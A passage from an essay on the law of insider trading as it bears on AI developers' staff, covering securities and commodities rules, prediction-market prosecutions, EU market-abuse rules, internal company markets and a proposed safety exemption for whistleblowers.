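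*Dirks* also doesn't protect employees from their employer. Equity Funding's employees did not expect Dirks to keep their information secret, and the Court decided only whether he had broken federal securities law. A developer could fire an engineer who leaked test results to an analyst, and could sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement. SB 53 does not protect reports to analysts or investors. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't cover disclosures to analysts either.

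Outsiders who discover a danger through their own research have much more freedom to trade. A security firm that tests a publicly available model owes no duty to the developer's shareholders, so it can short the stock and then publish an honest account of the flaw, as Muddy Waters did with pacemakers. The firm would have to consider the developer's terms of use.

### Event contracts

People who trade event contracts don't owe each other the duty that a company owes its shareholders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, therefore relies on the misappropriation theory. Its Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011, copies much of Rule 10b-5. An engineer who used an employer's secret test results to bet on an AI incident would deceive the employer much as O'Hagan deceived his firm.

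Insiders who trade on prediction markets would also find it harder to argue that the danger was too small to matter. A model's failed test may move its developer's share price by only 1%, but it could move a contract on that model's failure from 5 cents to 70.

Rule 180.1 covers an event contract only if the CFTC regulates that type of contract. Prosecutors usually call the contract a swap. The legal definition of a swap includes a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Judges disagree about how broadly to read those words, mostly in cases about sports contracts. Kalshi won in one federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, and lost in another, the Sixth (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*). The Ninth Circuit has since ruled too, and the three courts differ on how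 to classify the contracts and on when federal law overrides state law (Giovanetto, *Where The 3 Prediction Market Appellate Rulings Diverge*). In November, a federal judge in Manhattan decided that the sports contracts of another exchange, Novig, are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*).

The first criminal test is the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier who helped plan the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors accuse him of using what he knew to win $400,000 on Polymarket, and his trial was due to start on 7 December 2026 (Cohen (2026), in *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*). He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors argue that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" and so count as swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's approach (Tupikova (2026), in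 *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The judge left that question for the trial (Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

The case against Michele Spagnuolo is closer to an AI developer's circumstances, because the secrets he allegedly used belonged to a private employer. US authorities arrested Spagnuolo, an information security engineer at Google, in May. They accuse him of using Google's confidential data to bet on what people were searching for. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* puts the alleged winnings at more than $1.2 million. His lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

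Lawyers at Akin expect the Spagnuolo case to help settle how far US commodities law applies to trading abroad (*Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, Law360). The answer matters to AI developers' staff in cities such as London and Zurich.

A contract on an AI incident looks more like a swap than a contract on a football match does, because an incident could lose a developer customers and cost an insurer money, and either might want to hedge against it. Rule 180.1 would therefore probably apply to engineers who trade these contracts. If the courts read "swap" narrowly, the rule might not cover insiders, but the exchanges would lose their main argument against state gambling laws. Prosecutors could still charge insiders with wire fraud, which doesn't depend on the definition of a swap. In a 1987 case about a newspaper columnist's tips, the Supreme Court held that an employer's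 confidential business information is property that an employee can steal by fraud.

The CFTC has become friendlier to the exchanges but not to insiders. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Regulatory Path for Prediction Markets Not Slowing Courts* reports that the agency withdrew proposed rules that would have effectively banned sports contracts. DeFi Rate's *CFTC's First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged* calls the agency's suit against Van Dyke its first insider-trading suit over event contracts. The law still lets the CFTC block contracts that involve illegal acts if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A contract on whether an AI agent will break into a government computer might be one.

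Representative Ritchie Torres responded to the Maduro bets with a bill to restrict federal officials' trading in prediction markets. The bill would not cover a private developer's staff, though a similar rule could affect government scientists who test models before release.

Employers and exchanges can act against trading before courts decide whether it is legal. OpenAI could fire an employee for betting on its products without proving that the contracts were swaps, and Kalshi's ban on developers' staff applies even to an engineer whose information turns out to be trivial.

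### Europe's stricter rule

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation bars people from trading on precise, unpublished information that would probably have a significant effect on a price, if they know or should know that it is inside information. The ban applies even if nobody breached a trust, so Dirks's clients would have been at much greater legal risk under it. It also covers people who cancel an order because of inside information, whereas American law generally doesn't penalize people for not trading.

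The regulation applies to shares that trade on a European venue, wherever the trader is. Many American shares also trade in Germany, so an engineer in San Francisco can't assume that only American law applies. Passing on inside information is itself an offence unless it is a normal part of someone's job, though the regulation makes some allowance for journalism and for reports of wrongdoing.

### Markets inside the company

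Employees who trade in an internal market within its rules are not committing misappropriation, because their employer invited them to bet on its secrets and so was not deceived. Gambling laws generally apply only when players risk something of value, which is why companies supply the stakes. If staff bet their own money, the contracts might also be swaps, which ordinary individuals may trade only on a regulated exchange. Using play money, or offering prizes with free entry, avoids most of these problems.

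Paying in points instead of dollars doesn't solve the earlier problem that a staff price may be inside information, which could force a listed developer to restrict its employees' share trading. Suppose a contract on a serious accident rises from 5% to 20%, and the accident would cut the company's value by 12%. Everyone who sees the new price has learned something worth about 1.8% of the share price.

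If a jump in the accident contract's price led to a ban on selling shares, staff would have a new reason to keep that price down. An employee who planned to sell shares next week might buy contracts that pay if no accident happens. Preset selling plans for all employees, which Anthropic reportedly considered, would reduce this conflict because planned sales could continue. The company could also show the price only to its directors and a few safety staff, but then traders would learn less from one another.

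American companies have no general duty to publish everything that investors would like to know, so a developer could usually keep the internal price private. But if it claimed in a prospectus that staff saw little risk in a model while the price was 20%, investors could use the price to argue that executives knew the claim was misleading. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might also apply. European rules, by contrast, normally require a listed company to publish inside information promptly.

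Victims of an accident could also demand the trading records. Their lawyer could tell a jury that the company's own engineers had put the chance of disaster at one in five and that the company had released the model anyway. This may be why some legal departments would prefer not to have a market. But test reports and emails create the same exposure, as Boeing's internal messages did, and if the market had put the chance at 1%, the company could show the jury that estimate.

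Directors also face some risk if they avoid such information. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, expect a board to make a good-faith effort to monitor the dangers most central to the business. In 2021 a judge there let shareholders pursue a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to oversee aircraft safety, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. An internal market could help a board show that it was paying attention, but ignoring a high price would make the board's position worse.

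### A safety exemption

Congress could change the rules to let employees trade on genuine safety concerns. Macey's argument about whistleblowers would support this, and the economic case for insider trading would support an even wider exemption. A cautious version might require employees to report the danger to a regulator first, wait two weeks, disclose the trade and accept a limit on the profit. The law would also have to override employment contracts that forbid such trades.

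The hardest objection is that the engineer's reward comes from the people who buy the shares. If the engineer sells 10,000 shares at $80 and the price falls to $60 when the truth comes out, the buyers lose $200,000 that they might have avoided losing. The Supreme Court's majority in *Dirks* had a good answer to this in Secrist's case, because exposing the fraud saved many other investors from becoming victims. But exposing a dangerous model might save people who own no shares. It seems arbitrary to make whoever bought stock that week pay to protect them, when a fine on the developer or a public fund could cover the engineer's reward instead.

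An engineer who has bet against the company is also a less credible witness. The company's lawyers would ask how much the engineer stood to gain if people believed the warning, and officials might reasonably discount it. The line between safety concerns and other bad news would also be hard to police, because almost any bad news about a model, including a delay or a disappointing test score, can be described as a safety concern, and staff would have a reason to describe it that way.

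Supporters can reply that bounties are slow, that the current rules leave a contractor with almost nothing, and that the waiting period would let regulators act before anyone traded. But if regulators do act in those two weeks, the report was enough by itself and the trade adds only a reward. The exemption would matter most when officials ignored the report, as they ignored Equity Funding's employees.

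For that case, lawmakers could protect the disclosure instead of the trade. An engineer whose report had gone unanswered could then give the evidence to an outside evaluator, a journalist or even an analyst without being fired or sued, provided the engineer took no payment from anyone who traded. *Dirks* already allows the recipients to sell. Dangerous technical details would still need to stay confidential, so the law might restrict those to a qualified evaluator and let the engineer tell the others only that a serious test had failed.
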